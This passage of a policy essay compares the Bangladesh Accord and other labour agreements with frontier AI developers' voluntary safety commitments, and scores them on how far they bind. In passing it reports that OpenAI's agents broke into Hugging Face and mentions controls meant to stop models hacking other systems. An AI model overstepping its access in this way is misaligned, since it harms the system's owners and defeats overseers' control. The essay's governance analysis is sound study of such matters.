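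Courts can also turn voluntary norms into law. In a 2021 climate case, a court in The Hague used the United Nations' non-binding guiding principles on business and human rights to interpret Shell's unwritten duty of care under Dutch law. It held that it did not matter whether Shell had endorsed the principles. An appeal court rejected the claim against Shell in 2024, but it also relied on such principles to interpret the duty. A judge may therefore hold a company to the principles of a widely accepted code even if the company refuses to sign it.

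Codes can also build practical ability. *Virtue out of necessity?* (Locke, Amengual and Mangla, 2009) argues that critics overlook how brands and managers in many of the same factories solve problems together and share good methods. *Production Goes Global* (Distelhorst and colleagues, 2015) studied the electronics company Hewlett-Packard and found that businesses and local civil society groups could raise standards together even where the state was ineffective. The Gap study suggests that such help needs to be backed by a threat, though it does not show that the threat would have worked without the help.

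Codes seem to work best where they are least needed, which is a difficulty for this defence. *Codes in Context* (Toffel, Short and Ouellet) found that suppliers follow codes more closely in countries with strict labour laws and a free press. Nike's audit scores were also higher in countries with a stronger rule of law. Brands had presented codes as a substitute for weak governments, but codes apparently depend a good deal on governments. This is a reason to want both a private code and legislation for AI.

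*Checking Boxes Cheating Workers* (Partners for Dignity & Rights, 2025) also warns that new supply chain laws, such as the European Union's, may make social audits a permanent part of regulation despite their record. Human Rights Watch particularly objects to "safe harbors", rules that protect a company from penalties or lawsuits because it has passed an audit or holds a certificate. Under such a rule, a company in KiK's position could have used the factory's certificate as a defence against claims by the families in Karachi. Ball's proposal for frontier AI includes a protection of this type. If a certifier missed serious problems, as the inspectors at Ali Enterprises did, people harmed by misuse of a certified developer's models might have no recourse against the developer.

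## Legally binding agreements between brands and unions

Before the fire in Karachi, KiK had made no promise about factory safety that a union could enforce. Eight months after the fire, other clothing brands began signing a contract that let unions enforce the brands' promises about safety at their suppliers in Bangladesh.

People often treat "legally binding" as a yes-or-no matter, but a contract can bind a company to very little. Five tests give a better idea of how far a promise binds:

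1. Is the duty specific enough for an outsider to tell when the company has broken it?
2. Can someone other than the company enforce it?
3. Does a neutral person decide disputes?
4. Does losing a dispute cost the company enough to matter?
5. Does the company have to stay, or can it leave whenever it likes?

Nike's 1998 promises failed four of the five tests. They did fairly well on the first, because anyone can check whether a worker meets a minimum age by looking at a birth certificate.

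### Rana Plaza

On 23 April 2013, large cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed a bank, shops and several clothing factories. The bank and shops stayed shut the next day, but several thousand garment workers went back in under pressure from their managers. They had no union strong enough to back them if they refused. The building collapsed and killed 1,134 people. *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017), which compares the two safety schemes that followed, reports that two of the factories had gone through social audits shortly before the collapse.

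Three weeks later, the union federations IndustriALL and UNI signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. IndustriALL represents manufacturing workers around the world, and UNI represents shop staff and other workers. Forty brands and eight Bangladeshi unions initially joined them, and the number of brands reached 220 by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. Four campaign groups signed only as witnesses.

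### What the brands agreed to

The seven-page *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) gave brands and unions up to three seats each on a steering committee. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, provided a neutral chair. The committee appointed a chief safety inspector who could not work for any brand, factory or union, but it could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports without clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence.

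Inspectors had two weeks to send a report to the factory, its workers' representatives and the brands. The chief inspector then had to publish it within six weeks, along with any repair plan. Brands had to make their suppliers carry out the repairs on a mandatory schedule. If a factory refused to take part, its brands had to warn it and, if that failed, stop buying from it.

Brands also had to negotiate prices and terms that made the repairs "financially feasible" for the factory. They could do this through loans, joint investment or direct payment. For the first two years, they had to keep orders from their main suppliers at or above previous levels, as long as the business remained commercially viable. Each brand also paid up to $500,000 a year towards the programme's running costs.

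Any party could take a dispute to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide it by majority vote. The losing side could appeal to an arbitrator, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the arbitrator's award.

The Accord does well on most of the five tests. An outsider can tell whether a report came out on time or whether a brand dropped a factory that refused repairs, but would find it much harder to tell whether a price made repairs "financially feasible". The unions could enforce these duties, though an individual worker could not. The text sets no fine for a breach, so the penalty depended on what an arbitrator awarded. Brands had no right to resign during the five years, but they did not have to sign again afterwards.

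### The brands' own version

Walmart, Gap and other North American companies refused to sign the Bangladesh Accord. They objected to the unions' role and to binding arbitration, according to *Multinational enforcement of labor law*. In July 2013 they launched the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which grew to 29 members. Under its founding documents, its main purpose was to further the members' "common business interests" by making factories safer.

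The table draws on the Accord's text, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety's *Members Agreement* and Donaghey and Reinecke's account.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Equal numbers of brands and unions, with a neutral chair | Four brand representatives, three outside experts, an independent chair and, until July 2015, the head of the factory owners' association |
| Choice of inspectors | The chief inspector chooses | Each brand chooses from an approved list |
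| Publication | Full report within six weeks | Monthly updates on faults and repairs |
| Repair deadlines | Mandatory schedule | "Reasonable timelines" |
| Factory that won't repair | Brands must warn it, then leave | Each brand decides for itself |
| Help with repair costs | Brands must make repairs affordable | Brands may offer loans |
| Existing orders | Brands maintain them for two years, with exceptions | No commitment |
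| Annual fee | Up to $500,000 | Up to $1 million |
| Complaints | Confidential process run by the chief inspector | Anonymous telephone helpline |
| Enforcement | Unions can go to arbitration, then to court | Only members, through internal procedures |
| Leaving early | No right to leave for five years | Allowed, for a fee |

The Alliance also described its agreement as legally binding. The Worker Rights Consortium's *FAQ on the Alliance* called this "extremely misleading" because the brands had no binding duty on the issues that mattered most. It gave the example of the loan programme, which members were free to ignore.

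The law professor Björn Fasterling is fairer to the Alliance. In *Bangladesh Accord laws that lack bite*, he points out that companies joined both schemes voluntarily and that Alliance members were legally bound to fund theirs. If one of the largest members had resigned after a year, it would have owed $3 million on top of the $2 million it had already paid, but a member that stopped buying from Bangladesh altogether paid no exit fee.

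The Alliance therefore does reasonably well on the test about leaving but fails the one about enforcement. Its members agreed that their promises gave no rights to anyone outside the Alliance, and they gave up the right to sue each other. They could rewrite the agreement by a two-thirds vote. The exit fee kept brands paying into a safety programme, but it gave workers and unions no way to make a brand drop a dangerous factory.

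### The same cracks under three regimes

Suppose an inspector finds cracks in a factory's ground-floor columns. Two thousand people are due at work there the next morning, and the owner has to ship an order for three brands within three days.

An ordinary social auditor comes to check time cards and fire extinguishers, and may know nothing about a building's columns. If the auditor does mention cracks, they go into a confidential report for the client, which may arrive days or weeks later.

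An inspector for the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety would have to warn the managers, the workers' committee, the local building department and the Alliance's members immediately, and recommend evacuation if necessary. That warning might be enough to save everyone. If the owner ignored it, each brand would decide for itself whether to keep buying from the factory. The Alliance's *Members Agreement Amendment 1* (2014) gave a worker the right to refuse to enter if she had good reason to believe there was "an imminent and serious danger to his/her life", a right the agreement did not include for the Alliance's first nine months.

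An Accord inspector would also have to warn the unions that signed the Accord, and would order a repair plan. A worker could refuse to enter without losing pay if she had good reason to think the building unsafe, even if she could not show that her life was in immediate danger. This lower standard matters when a manager insists that the building has been checked. If the factory punished her, it would lose every Accord brand as a customer, whereas the Alliance let each member decide whether to stop buying from it.

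Neither inspector could order the factory to close, because only the Bangladeshi government had that power. Arbitration would not help on Wednesday morning either, because workers' safety in the first few hours depends on how quickly they hear about the cracks and whether they can afford to stay outside. Arbitration becomes useful later, when the owner has ignored the repair plan for six months and one of the brands is still placing orders with him.

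If the factory did close for repairs, some workers might prefer to be under the Alliance, which paid up to two months' wages from its own fund, often within days. The Accord entitled workers to as much as six months' pay, but the factory owner had to provide it, and unions had to press owners for the money. Donaghey and Reinecke looked at eight Accord factories that closed permanently, whose workers were entitled to four months' pay. Workers at one received the full amount, workers at three received two or three months' pay, and unions were still negotiating over the other four.

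### Repairs and complaints

The Alliance had a higher headline rate of corrected faults than the Accord. Its factories had corrected 93 percent of their faults by the end of 2018, according to New Age's *Alliance announces end of its tenure* (2018), and 90 percent of the most life-critical ones, according to The Financial Express' *93pc remediation of Alliance units done* (2018). The Accord's factories had reached 84 percent in April 2018, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Five years after Rana Plaza, the need for the Bangladesh Accord persists* (2018).

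The Alliance had seven more months to reach its figure and fewer than half as many factories. It was also quicker to drop slow ones. By September 2016 it had suspended 97 of roughly 600 factories, while the Accord had cut off 41 of about 1,500. The Alliance eventually dropped 178. If 650 factories remained, the 178 had fixed half their faults before leaving, and every factory started with the same number of faults, the combined rate would be 84 percent. The Accord's rate needs a similar correction, though probably a smaller one.

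These figures do not show that a binding contract gets more repairs done. The Alliance's members' agreement let each brand decide what to do about a dangerous factory, but in practice every member stopped buying from a suspended factory. Donaghey and Reinecke argue that the Accord was partly responsible, since journalists and campaigners kept comparing the two schemes and the Alliance had to avoid looking lax. The schemes also shared factories, agreed on common building standards and accepted each other's inspections. We therefore cannot know how strict the Alliance would have been without the Accord.

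Buildings became safer under both. LSE Business Review (2019) reports that since 2015 no worker had died in an Accord-listed factory from a hazard that the Accord covered. This excludes the 13 people killed in July 2017 when a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a listed factory, because the Accord's inspectors did not check boilers at the time.

By October 2016 the Alliance's worker helpline had taken 98,580 calls in a little over two years, about a fifth of them concerning safety. Workers could report hazards such as locked exits anonymously. The Accord had received only 67 complaints, 24 from unions, but it could do more about them. At one Dhaka factory, managers forced nine workers to resign after their union reported overloaded floors. The Accord investigated for six months and ordered the factory to rehire them and pay their lost wages, or lose its Accord customers, and the factory complied.

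BEO Apparel, a supplier to the German discount chain Lidl, sacked 48 workers who had attended a meeting called by the Accord. It refused to reinstate them, and attackers beat a union leader and employees with iron bars in front of the Accord's negotiators. The owner then closed the factory. The sacked union members received back pay and severance but had no jobs to return to. When a brand's strongest threat is to leave, an owner can close the factory rather than comply, and the workers lose their jobs.

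### Two brands in arbitration

In 2016 IndustriALL and UNI brought arbitration cases against two fashion brands. They alleged that the brands had not made their suppliers repair hazards on time or ensured that the factories could afford the work.

Roger Alford, an arbitration scholar at Notre Dame Law School, welcomed the Accord but criticised the drafting of its arbitration clause (*Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)*, 2013). The clause named neither a place for the hearings nor an institution to run them, so the parties had to settle both after the dispute began. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), the three arbitrators were in place in February 2017, seven months after the first claim. They ruled only in September that the claims could go ahead. They also ordered that the brands' names stay secret.

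Both brands settled before the main hearing, one in December 2017 and the other in January 2018. The second agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for supply chain workers, according to IndustriALL. The repair money comes to at most about $13,000 a factory, but the total of $2.3 million nearly equals the $2.5 million that a brand could owe in programme fees over the Accord's five years. The arbitrators closed the cases in July 2018, after both brands had done what they promised.

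IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* acknowledges that private lawyers represented the unions free of charge. A claimant without such help might have had to give up. Secrecy also spared the brands the bad publicity that gives most campaigns their leverage. Since both cases settled, no arbitrator decided what a brand must do to make repairs affordable.

Still, two large companies paid because a union could take them to arbitration over a safety promise, whereas the workers who sued Wal-Mart over its code of conduct got nothing.

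### The Accord in 2026

The unions and brands renewed the Accord in 2018, this time naming The Hague and the Permanent Court of Arbitration in the contract. In 2021 they turned it into the International Accord, which could expand to other countries and now covers Pakistan. According to the International Accord (2026), it had 300 signatories by September 2026, the most of any version, and they bought from more than 2,000 factories employing 3.4 million people. The current agreement dates from November 2023 and renews automatically after three years for another three.

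The Accord's main duties have survived. The International Accord's *Accord Guide for Potential Signatories* (2024) lists an independent complaints process, arbitration in The Hague and the obligation to stop doing business with suppliers that still refuse to take part after a warning.

Since 2020, however, a local body called the RMG Sustainability Council has run the inspections in Bangladesh, and factory owners now have as many seats on its board as the brands or the unions do, according to the International Accord's *CSSP Bangladesh Agreement* (2023). The Accord's founders had deliberately kept the owners out. Including them may make the programme easier to sustain, but it also gives them a say in how their own buildings are inspected. The Accord's steering committee still enforces the brands' duties.

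In Pakistan, more than 100 brands had renewed the agreement by early 2026. Hugo Boss, the Polish company LPP and two others said they would not, which IndustriALL called "completely unacceptable". No contract obliged them to renew, so IndustriALL could do little more than criticise them.

### Wages, conditions and safety committees

*The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023) found that garment workers' conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations after the collapse, a large effect, and that their wages rose by about 10 percent, although higher safety costs might have lowered their pay. The study used six rounds of Bangladesh's labour force survey to compare garment workers with other workers, in the districts that contained most export factories and elsewhere, before and after the collapse.

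In an earlier draft, Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020) reached the opposite conclusion on pay. They compared garment workers with a weighted mix of workers in similar industries and estimated that women's wages were about 20 percent lower three years after the disaster. The published version supersedes the draft, but the large change shows how much the estimate depends on the comparison group.

Both versions measure the combined effect of everything that followed the collapse, including the Alliance and a 77 percent rise in the garment industry's minimum wage, so neither isolates the effect of the Accord. The minimum wage rise alone could explain higher pay. The draft's index of conditions covered sick leave, maternity leave, injuries, abuse and dangerous work, so it would have missed most of the repairs to columns and fire exits.

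Boudreau's experiment on safety committees gives cleaner evidence on a narrower subject. Bangladesh had made the committees compulsory in 2013 but rarely enforced the law. The Alliance's 29 member buyers did enforce it, starting with 41 factories while another 43 waited. The first 41 had to draw up a plan for their committees and send proof that they had followed it. Repeated failure could lead to suspension.

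Compliance with the law rose by 0.20 standard deviations and measured safety by 0.15, both small effects. The share of workers visiting factory clinics fell by 15 to 16 percent. Recorded injuries rose slightly, probably because workers reported more minor ones. Nearly all the benefit went to well-managed factories. A few months after the intensive checks ended, compliance was still higher, but the safety gain was no longer statistically significant.

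Every buyer in this experiment belonged to the Alliance, so no union could have made them enforce anything, but they did so voluntarily and it had a small positive effect. A binding contract matters most for companies that would otherwise stop enforcing once public attention moves on. Alliance members were free to stop when their scheme closed at the end of 2018, though 22 of the 29 joined a successor called Nirapon.

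### Tomatoes

The Fair Food Program began on Florida's tomato farms. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' group, created it after winning agreements from fast-food chains through protests and boycotts. Taco Bell held out for almost four years before signing one in 2005.

Large buyers sign contracts with the Coalition, agreeing to pay a premium, typically about a cent per pound of tomatoes, and to stop buying from any grower the programme suspends. Growers must follow a code of conduct and let inspectors in, and workers can call a hotline at any hour. The Fair Food Program's *2024 SOTP Report* (2025) covers pay, shade, drinking water, safe transport, housing and safety committees.

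A suspended grower's crop rots in the field, whereas a garment factory can sometimes survive a few weeks without orders. Suspension is therefore a quick and severe penalty that needs no court. Pacific Tomato Growers faced something similar before the programme existed, when Whole Foods stopped buying from it after a public outcry over its past links to certain labour contractors, ProPublica reports. Pacific and the Coalition launched the programme together in 2010.

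On the five tests, the buyers' main duty is even clearer than the Accord's, because an invoice shows whether a supermarket bought from a suspended grower. The Coalition can enforce the contract. Neutrality is more doubtful, because the council that inspects farms and decides on suspensions grew out of the Coalition's programme, and a grower might reasonably see it as being on the Coalition's side.

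By the end of 2025 the programme covered more than 20,000 farmworkers in nearly half of American states, and buyers had paid over $50 million in premiums, according to the Coalition of Immokalee Workers' *New ProPublica Feature Article* (2025). Over about 14 years, that is roughly $180 a year for each of 20,000 workers. The amount per worker was probably higher in the early years, when fewer workers shared the premiums. For most workers, protection from abuse must be worth more than the premium. The supermarket chains Kroger and Publix have refused to join for over a decade, as the Coalition of Immokalee Workers (2026) complains.

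In both designs, a company promises to penalise another party. A brand that drops a factory can buy shirts from another one, whereas an AI developer would have to agree to penalties for its own conduct.

### Why the brands signed

Unions and campaigners had a similar contract ready before Rana Plaza. In 2012 they asked brands to sign a memorandum on building safety that would take effect once four companies had joined. PVH, which owns Calvin Klein, and the German retailer Tchibo signed. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, Gap contributed to the text in 2011 but then refused to sign. In November 2012 a fire at another Bangladeshi factory, Tazreen Fashions, killed 112 people, and labels for one of Walmart's clothing lines were found in the ruins. Even after the fire, the memorandum did not get the four signatures it needed.

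So a deadly disaster and a famous label were not enough by themselves. Rana Plaza killed ten times as many people, and television covered the search for survivors for weeks. Searchers found labels from brands such as Benetton, which had at first denied any link to the factories. H&M was among the first to sign, although it had no known supplier in the building. As the largest buyer of Bangladeshi clothes, it had good reason to fear that the next collapse would involve one of its suppliers.

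The brands could also sign with IndustriALL and UNI, which, unlike a crowd of angry shoppers, had members, permanent staff and the legal standing to make a contract and bring a claim under it years later. The earlier memorandum had settled much of the wording, so the unions could present a text while executives were still frightened.

The cost was also low. Suppose a brand buys 50 million garments a year at $4 each. The Accord's maximum fee would add one cent to each garment. If a factory that makes 5 million garments a year needs $250,000 of repairs, spreading that over five years would add another cent. (These figures are invented, apart from the fee.) A brand that refused risked being blamed if another thousand workers died, so it had reason to pay the two cents even if it cared little about workers.

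### What the agreements left out

The Accord covered fire, electrical and structural safety. It set no wage and did not require factories to recognise a union. Workers registered about 228 new unions between mid-2013 and the end of 2014, but the government then began rejecting more applications (Anner 2018, *Binding Power*). Donaghey and Reinecke report that it rejected 73 percent in 2015. These rejections weakened the Accord, which relied on unions to bring complaints and accompany inspectors.

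Many factories also remained outside both schemes. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Five Years After Rana Plaza* (2018) concluded that Western brands had made their suppliers safer but that thousands of other sites still needed repairs.

Above all, brands kept their freedom to bargain over price. Factory owners paid for most of the repairs while buyers pressed them to charge less, according to the 2020 draft by Bossavie and colleagues. Some owners responded by raising workers' production targets, and others went out of business. The duty to make repairs affordable was the only part of the Accord that applied to price negotiations. A brand could still help pay for a fire door and then recover the money by demanding a lower price on its next order. No arbitrator has ruled on whether that would break the agreement.

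## What AI developers have promised and how far it binds them

Frontier developers have made voluntary commitments, several of them at the request of presidents and prime ministers, but none has signed a binding agreement like the Bangladesh Accord. Four of the leading companies have since weakened the most demanding commitment, a promise to stop building a model that proves too dangerous.

### Who asked for the promises

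In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight pledges to the Biden White House. Among other things, they promised to have people inside and outside the company test new models before release, to protect model weights from theft and to report publicly on what their models could do. By July 2024, nine more companies had joined. The pledges were to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Pledges about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then available.

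The British and South Korean governments obtained the next set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, later 20, agreed to publish a safety framework by the following February. In such a framework, a company names the capabilities it considers dangerous, explains how it will test for them and says what it will do if a model has them. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below a threshold, but each company chose its own threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks on their own initiative.

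On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord with President Trump, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The White House also calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Under the accord, each company should have controls that monitor its models' capabilities and stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team should check the controls and an outside auditor assess whether they work, and an independent committee of the board should receive both sets of findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced any way to enforce it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

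The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the president's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

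Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a permanent body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies modelled it on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

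Without that oversight, the new body would lack the legal backing that makes FINRA effective. American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels has to give up that business. The SEC also supervises FINRA's rules. A developer that disliked a ruling by the Standards Authority could presumably resign and carry on, unless the founders find another way to deter members from leaving. The founders have not yet said what powers the authority would have.

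The newest promises date from December 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies accepted ten principles for "responsible development" after a meeting with King Charles III at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that runs conferences, drafted the principles, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

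None of these commitments came from a pressure campaign that made a company accept a specific demand. Public alarm certainly helped, especially in September 2026, two months after OpenAI acknowledged its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, but it was mostly executives and officials who settled the terms. The unions in Bangladesh insisted on arbitration because they expected some brands to break their word and would have to deal with the consequences. Nobody with that reason to distrust the companies helped write the AI commitments.

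The table applies the five tests of a binding promise to the main ones.

| Commitment | Who started it | Clear duty | Outside enforcer | Neutral judge | Costly breach | Must stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, 2023 | US government | Rarely | None | None | Embarrassment only | No |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | British and South Korean governments | Publishing a framework, yes; where to set thresholds, no | None | None | Embarrassment only | No |
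| Companies' own frameworks | Companies; California now requires them | Varies, sometimes detailed | California's attorney general | A court | Up to $1 million per violation | No, the company can rewrite them |
| Joint Commitment, 2026 | US government and companies | Hiring an auditor, yes; how good the controls must be, no | None | None | No set penalty | No |
| Standards Authority, planned | Companies | Not yet written | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

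Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, defends the accord as "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open. The accord also did not depend on Congress, which has not agreed on a law.

The White House can also force a company's models out of public use, as it did in June 2026 by applying export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that federal review of new models has since been "voluntary" in name only. Fear of displeasing the president might therefore make a company hesitate to leave the accord, but the president could punish or forgive a company whether or not it had kept the accord.

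### How companies kept the earlier pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies' disclosures against the eight pledges of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

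A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, so some of those companies may have good security but withhold the details to avoid helping thieves. The public can't tell whether they do, and the pledges did not require companies to show that they were complying.

The Seoul promise to publish a framework was easier to check. By the end of 2025, twelve of the 20 companies had published one, according to the evaluator METR. Some of the twelve were months late, and the other eight faced no consequences beyond criticism.

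Vague wording made the Seoul commitments hard to enforce even against companies that had agreed to them. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report, and published a short one about three weeks later. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, protested outside Google DeepMind's London office and organised a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. The commitments call for "public transparency" but set no deadline for it after a release, so the campaigners couldn't prove a breach, and an arbitrator might well have found for Google.

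### The July 2026 index

The most prominent scorecard comes from the Future of Life Institute, a charity that organised the October 2025 call to halt work on superintelligence. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. They relied mainly on published policies, research and disclosures, and on a survey that five of the companies completed.

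Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the scores as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. No company scored above a C- in the index's existential safety category, which covers the risk of losing control of very capable systems.

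Mistral, a French company that publishes its model weights, objected that the index penalises open models. It said its customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and that outsiders can examine an open model. This objection is reasonable for uses such as a bank's chatbot, but much less convincing for catastrophic misuse, because customers can also remove safety controls.

Axios points out that the panel includes well-known people who already worry about advanced AI, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A panel of industry engineers would probably have given higher grades. The three companies that failed were among the four that did not answer the survey, which may have lowered their scores, although the fourth, Alibaba, did not fail. Because the reviewers relied heavily on documents, a company could raise its grade by writing better ones. eWEEK notes that the scores don't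 certify how safely any model performs.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, some of them by making the pause depend on competitors. This is the index's most important finding, and anyone can check it without relying on the panel's opinions by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies.

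### How the promise to pause changed

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements. It dropped that commitment in the February 2026 version. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe", because the least careful companies would set the pace. The new version included a narrower promise to delay if Anthropic believed both that it was ahead of other developers and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

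OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 barred it from further developing any model that still posed a "critical" risk after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would announce any such change and still keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, to avoid a race to the bottom.

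Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, it would "put on hold further deployment or development" or take other precautions. In February 2025 it added that its use of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It reasoned that society would be protected only if all the relevant companies took similar care. In its first framework, also from February 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model that crossed the framework's critical threshold.

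All three explanations are versions of the argument that if one company pauses, another will take the lead. This may be true, even though it suits the companies. In the earlier example of a software company asked to wait six months, nearly two-thirds of the cost came from customers lost to a rival. But each company decides for itself whether its rivals' behaviour excuses it. If they all reason this way, the least careful company sets the standard for the rest, which is the outcome Anthropic said it wanted to avoid.

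Clothing factories that broke a code of conduct usually kept the code and hid the breach, whereas the developers openly changed their policies. That is more honest, and a company has every right to change a purely voluntary policy. But a campaigner who wins a promise to pause should expect the developer to withdraw it at about the time keeping it becomes expensive.

### What already has legal force

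The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose voluntary promises deceive consumers. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and it accepted an order to stop. The commission later found that Facebook had violated the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

If a developer falsely announced in December that it had hired an independent auditor, the FTC could therefore treat the announcement as deceptive, provided it was likely to affect customers' choices. But consumers can't sue under this federal law, and a first offence usually brings an order rather than a fine. The FTC's chairman also helps to lead the task force that agreed the accord's deadlines (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026), so he would be investigating companies over an arrangement he helped to make.

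Investors have similar protection. In January 2019 a dam owned by the Brazilian mining company Vale collapsed and killed 270 people. The SEC alleged that Vale had obtained false certificates of the dam's stability while telling investors that it followed the strictest international practices. Vale agreed in 2023 to pay about $56 million. American courts are less receptive to complaints about general statements, such as a company's claim to care about safety, because they assume that sensible investors ignore such statements. A developer therefore takes less legal risk by making a vague promise than by making a specific one.

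State law goes further. The California law that protects some whistleblowers also requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with the framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about ten minutes' revenue for OpenAI. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect at the start of 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat offences.

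However, California doesn't dictate what the framework contains, and a company may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would have allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause just as it did. It requires a developer to keep its current promise, or at least to withdraw it publicly.

Even a current promise can be hard to interpret. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the California law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the group read OpenAI's framework as requiring any model with that rating to have extra safeguards against acting on aims of its own. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The Midas Project could only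 complain to the attorney general and the press, whereas a union that disagreed with a brand over a clause of the Accord could ask an arbitrator to interpret it.

People who have suffered harm can sue under older laws. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in under California's law against computer intrusion, which applies regardless of what a company has promised about safety.

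The contract that Hollywood's screenwriters won from the studios in 2023 meets the five tests far better than anything a developer has signed. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, secured it after a 148-day strike. A studio may not count AI-written text as a writer's work in order to cut that writer's pay or credit. It may not make writers use AI, and it must tell them when it gives them AI-generated material. The guild can take a studio to arbitration over a breach.

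The contract binds companies only as employers of writers, so Amazon's film studio has to follow it, but the part of Amazon that builds AI models gained no new duties. The two sides also left open whether anyone may train AI on the writers' scripts. The contract ran only until May 2026, so the guild had to bargain for its AI rules again.

### A contract for a frontier developer

Suppose a developer did agree to something like the Accord. An outline might look like this.

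| Term | Draft |
|---|---|
| Parties | The developer, a union that represents its technical staff, and a body that represents the public |
| Duty | The developer gives the inspector full access to each new frontier model for 21 days, and receives the inspector's report, before it releases the model. "Release" includes use by its own staff outside the teams that build and test the model. |
| Inspector | All parties choose the inspector together, and a neutral chair breaks any deadlock. The developer pays a year's fees in advance and can remove the inspector only for proven misconduct. All parties get each report at the same time, and the public gets a version without security secrets within six weeks. |
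| Arbitrator | Three arbitrators, whom the parties name when they sign, can issue an emergency order within five days. |
| Remedy | The arbitrators can order the developer to withdraw the model until it complies, and to pay $20 million for each day of early release into a fund for safety research. |
| Exit | Nobody can leave for two years. The developer can ask the arbitrators to suspend the duty if a rival releases a comparable model without inspection. |

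The duty is procedural because an arbitrator could not easily decide whether a model is "safe", but could certainly decide whether an inspector had 21 days with it. It need not delay a release if the inspector works alongside the developer's own testers. The duty covers internal use because a model can do damage before any customer sees it. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal, similarly recommends that audits cover internal deployment, security and how a company makes safety decisions (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). Three weeks may still be too short for any inspector to learn enough.

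Naming the arbitrators in advance would avoid a seven-month wait like the one in the Accord cases, during which a frontier model might go out of date.

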